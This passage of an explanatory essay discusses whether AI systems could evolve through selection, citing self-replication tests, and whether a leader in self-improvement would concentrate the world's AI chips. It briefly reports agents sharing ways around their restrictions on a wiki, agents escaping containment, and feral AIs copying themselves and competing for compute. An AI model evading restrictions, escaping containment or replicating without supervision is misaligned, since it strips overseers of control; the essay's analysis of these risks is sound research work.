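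Shared weights don't guarantee cooperation, however. The agents at the simulated conference all ran on the same model, yet some cheated while others protested. Hamilton's rule concerns what selection favours over many generations, and nobody had selected these agents for helping their copies. Their different behaviour must have come from chance or from what each had seen during the experiment.

### Exact copies and designed changes

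Selection requires variation, but computers can copy files perfectly. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which reproduce but don't mutate. If all new agents were exact copies, the mix could shift towards the best existing kind, but no better kind would appear.

A self-improvement loop is designed to produce variants. Agents running on the same weights can also differ in their instructions, memories and tools, and they can pass useful tricks to one another. For example, the OpenAI agents that used a German wiki to exchange ways around their restrictions could spread a behaviour without copying a model.

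Boudry and Friederich think large, planned changes make AI development less like Darwinian evolution, in which most changes are small and undirected. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a more worrying conclusion from the same difference. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect evolving AI to pass on what it has learned and to improve by design, without depending on chance mutations.

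In Harris's model, fitness can fall forever because AIs may design successors worse than themselves. But average fitness rises towards the best level that any AI in the tree can reach or approach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Some exact copying makes selection more reliable because a good design survives even if all its redesigned successors are worse.

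Harris's proof leaves out communication between AIs and any merging of their code. Both are common in real development, so the proof is weak evidence of how fast selection would work in practice.

### A scheduler that refuses

The variant takes over in 58 rounds only if agents that try to expand can do so. If a scheduler gives each owner a fixed share of the chips, the variant stays at 1 per cent however hard it tries to expand. Owners can still divide their share unevenly among their agents, as in a designed tournament, but selection then favours whatever the owner rewards.

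Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base their warning in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) on the difference between two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment. They want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

A scheduler can deny an AI access to chips only on the machines it manages. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, would be dangerous for all the reasons Hendrycks gives. They add that even feral AIs might plan their own development and so escape blind selection. That is not very reassuring, because the AIs would then be making the plans instead of people.

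### Whether models can copy themselves

The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. In a PNAS commentary, Boudry called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view of how close the danger is "overstated". Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near.

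Some evidence comes from tests of whether models can copy themselves. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that existing AI systems could carry out every step of copying themselves to other devices they had access to. However, the experimenters supplied the computing resources and treated acquiring them as a separate ability.

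The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tested both abilities with 20 families of self-replication tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 when tested on only the hardest versions. It could rent machines from cloud providers, but it had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. In December 2025 the institute reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests. The institute had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

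These scores can sound more alarming than they are. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 7 per cent of them has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A model that can do each task separately may also fail to do them all in a row. If copying required four steps and each worked 60 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would work 13 per cent of the time. Each copy would then need about eight attempts, on average, to leave one successor. For the population to grow while people are trying to shut it down, copies would have to average more than one successor each before they were shut down.

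The models in those tests are now old, however, and such chances can rise quickly. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the same sequence would work about two times in three. In 2026 companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. This shows that containment can fail, but competition would select for seizing compute only if escaped agents also obtained chips and made copies of themselves that differed, and did so repeatedly.

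In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls on its copying. They would assess the model and the whole system around it. Tests of a single copy can't identify when a deployment has reached that point, because they don't measure how many successors the copy leaves, how much those successors differ, or whether the ones that take more compute leave more copies.

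## Whether the leader in self-improvement ends up with the chips

A company with a better model can buy chips rather than seize them, because the model brings in customers and investors. The chips then help the company produce better models. This financial loop runs alongside the one in which AI systems do research. If the financial loop is strong enough, whoever leads in self-improvement could end up with most of the world's AI chips.

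### The loop through money

Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Three elasticities from that condition return here: $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ (how past discoveries affect new ones), $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ (how efficiency affects capability) and $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$ (how capability affects discovery). The new ones are $\varepsilon_{\text{revenue}}$, the effect of capability on revenue, $\varepsilon_{\text{training}}$, the effect of training compute and data on capability, and $\varepsilon_{\text{lab}}$, the effect on discovery of compute for experiments and research agents. Progress keeps accelerating if

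$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{research}}}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}}}_{\text{AI does research}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{\text{revenue}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{training}}}_{\text{money buys training}} + \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{revenue}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{lab}}}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}}}_{\text{money buys research compute}} > 1$$

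Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.8, so progress would fade without more chips. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{revenue}}$ each be 0.5, $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ 1, $\varepsilon_{\text{training}}$ 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{lab}}$ 0.3. Money then adds 0.1 through training and 0.3 through research compute, bringing the total to 1.2, so progress accelerates. If a price war cuts $\varepsilon_{\text{revenue}}$ to 0.2, the total falls to 0.96 and progress fades.

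The condition comes from a more general result. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

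That result concerns a whole economy, but a single company can also take revenue from its competitors. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 illustrates how strong one company's loop can be. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the second.

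The formula assumes that 1 per cent more revenue buys 1 per cent more new chips. This is reasonable for a small buyer, but a very large one would push up the price.

### Two companies with 60 and 40 per cent of the chips

Suppose two companies rent a fixed stock of chips, and the leader has 60 per cent and the follower 40 per cent. Capability is proportional to chips, so the leader's model is 1.5 times as capable as the follower's. Each year both companies spend all their revenue on next year's chips, and rents adjust until each company's share of the chips equals its share of the spending.

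Let revenue be proportional to capability raised to the power $\theta$. If $\rho_n$ is the leader's chips divided by the follower's in year $n$, then

$$\rho_{n+1} = \rho_n^{\,\theta}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the split never changes. If $\theta$ is above 1, returns to capability are rising, perhaps because most customers want the best model and little else. If $\theta$ is below 1, returns are falling, perhaps because the second-best model is good enough for most work.

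| Year | Leader's share, rising returns ($\theta = 1.2$) | Leader's share, falling returns ($\theta = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 53% |
| 10 | 92% | 51% |

After one year the two cases are hard to tell apart, so a regulator who wants clear evidence of concentration might have to wait several years.

Copying can erode the leader's advantage even when returns to capability are rising. If the follower copies enough of the leader's methods, 1.5 times the chips might make the leader only 1.36 times as capable ($1.5^{0.75}$). The exponent on the chip ratio is then $0.75 \times 1.2 = 0.9$, which is below 1, so the leader's advantage slowly shrinks.

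### Why a lead might grow

A company whose AI improves itself faster can afford to pay more for chips. Suppose a chip-hour rents for $8 and a company's agents do $10 of useful work with it. If better software doubles the work they do in that hour, the company can pay up to $20 for it and outbid any rival that still uses the old software. It would keep buying chip-hours until the work it could do with another one was worth less than the rent.

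Chips can also move to the leader without anyone building new ones. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. xAI had spare chips, and renting them out was worth more to its owner than using them to develop AI.

Easy access to finance is another advantage. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that for most of the year large AI companies and cloud providers reserved nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years. Smaller developers had little left to rent for shorter periods.

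Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's threefold. If the two companies started with 20 per cent and kept outgrowing the world at that rate, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. It also covers the two companies' combined share, not a single leader's. Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI but was probably growing faster, which suggests that a follower with a fast-growing business can close a gap in chips.

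### Why rivals might keep their chips

Chip production limits what the leader's money can buy. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. While supply is short, part of a higher bid becomes profit for the seller, and any of that profit paid out to shareholders buys no chips for the leader. Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

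If the largest AI companies absorbed most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The economy could afford that only if AI were already speeding up its growth dramatically.

Several powerful companies also own chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. Google also designs its own chips, so a rival can't shut it out by buying everything Nvidia makes. But Google rents chips to other AI companies, so owning them doesn't guarantee that they will be available for its own models.

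Followers can also copy the leader. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. That lead is short enough that many customers can wait for the cheaper version.

Customers' choices have already weakened the loop through money. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes a plunge in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. People used far more AI, but growth in spending on it slowed sharply. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that the businesses that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest. This suggests $\varepsilon_{\text{revenue}}$ fell during 2026, at least for business customers.

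Antitrust law offers limited protection. Winning customers with a better product and spending the proceeds on chips is generally legal. Authorities can challenge mergers or exclusive supply deals that shut out competitors, but such cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024. Over a period that long, the leaders in Epoch AI's illustration would nearly triple their share.

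### Licences for remote use

Governments can also decide who may bid for computing power. Chinese developers had used Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

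Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May, is among the companies likely to lose chips. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and some access may continue under licence. If the forecast is right, though, the rule will slow one of the developers that keep the leaders' prices down.

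The chips go back on the market, so American companies can now rent capacity that Chinese companies used before. SemiAnalysis put the freed capacity at about 300 megawatts. According to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, the head of one cloud company guessed that it might be a gigawatt, but didn't expect even that to cause a glut. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to take the lead, but it may help an American leader extend its own.

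### How a close race affects caution

The distribution of chips also affects how carefully companies work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus $s$ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

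A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures rivalry. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The closest follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected value of about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $(1-e)s$. The leader can therefore afford to be only as careful as

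$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Reducing $e$ to 0.4 lowers it to 50 per cent, and at 0.2 the leader can take every precaution.

The race can be more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose two teams with $e = 1$ each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose $s = 0.5$ and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Teams cut their precautions most when they know the race is close. When nobody knows the capabilities, adding teams raises the chance of disaster, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent.

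In this model, the world is safer when the leader has a long lead, which is an argument for letting chips concentrate. But it leaves out what the winner might do with its power, and assumes that a safe AI is good whoever controls it. It also fixes each team's capability before the race starts, so no team can buy chips, copy a rival or improve itself. It treats precautions only as a disadvantage, although real customers may prefer a safer product. Teams also can't make agreements. Disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose could make an uncontrolled race more reckless by revealing how close it is, but companies would need them to check that everyone was keeping to a cap.

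### Chip demand at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared the demand for tokens with what the world's chips could supply. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, ran Kimi K2.6. These chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as coding agents' requests sometimes do.

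Epoch AI estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, a market with ten times the capacity it needed would run short in a little over two years. Capacity for long requests might already have been short. The demand figures are rough. The upper estimate assumes that everyone who writes software with AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at the most enthusiastic companies. The growth rate for demand comes from token counts that mix small, cheap models with large ones.

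Prices suggested a chip shortage for most of the year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand chips as sold out from February to April. Even in the three months to early December, the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on one index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, excluding any sales of data-centre computing chips to China. That is 12 per cent more than in the quarter just reported, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the next quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only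 about 4 per cent. Total revenue had grown 20 per cent in the previous quarter.

There were also signs of spare capacity. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the newer B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s (*SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*).

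In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen start-ups quietly looking for others to rent their spare servers. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, adds that one of the companies offering servers earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business. He also reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise money even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, so investors may be becoming a less reliable source of funding for the loop.

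These reports describe different parts of the market, so they can all be true. SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply, some of it due in 2027, and sees no drop in demand. Developers that signed long contracts during a shortage may have overestimated their needs. If they can resell the excess, chips will go to whoever values them most, which might be the leader or a small rival that couldn't get any before.

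### How much of the demand comes from self-improvement

A company that wants chips for its research agents looks much like one that wants them to serve customers. Neither Nvidia's revenue nor the average rental price of chips shows which use the chips are for.

OpenAI and Anthropic used at most about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending that year and 60 per cent of Anthropic's, so research at the two companies used very roughly 8 to 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. This is a generous estimate of their self-improvement demand, because it includes experiments that people would have run without help from AI. Most chips did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

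The part that pays for research agents was probably much smaller. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and each used $600 of inference a day, the median in August 2026, for 250 days a year, the total would be $300 million. That is 0.6 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026. However, the average researcher may use several times the median, and the figure leaves out the experiments that agents start. Median use also quadrupled between June and August, and two more fourfold increases would bring the total to about a tenth of the $50 billion.

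Cluster rents, together with slower growth in customers' spending, also suggest that demand for training held up better than demand for serving customers. Training a large model requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while many customer requests can run on smaller groups. Musk said in December that rents were still rising steeply for large, well-connected clusters and had fallen mainly for those with fewer than 5,000 chips. But Musk rents out large clusters, so he has a financial interest in this claim, and companies can train bigger models without using AI to do research.

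Even a company's stated reason for renting chips can mislead. SpaceX was looking for chips to answer questions from users of Grok, its AI model, which a survey of the rental market would count as customer demand. But Musk wanted them so that all the capacity in Colossus 2 that SpaceX hadn't rented out could go to training. To separate the two kinds of demand properly, outsiders would need to know how much compute companies give to research agents and to the experiments those agents start, and no company publishes either figure.
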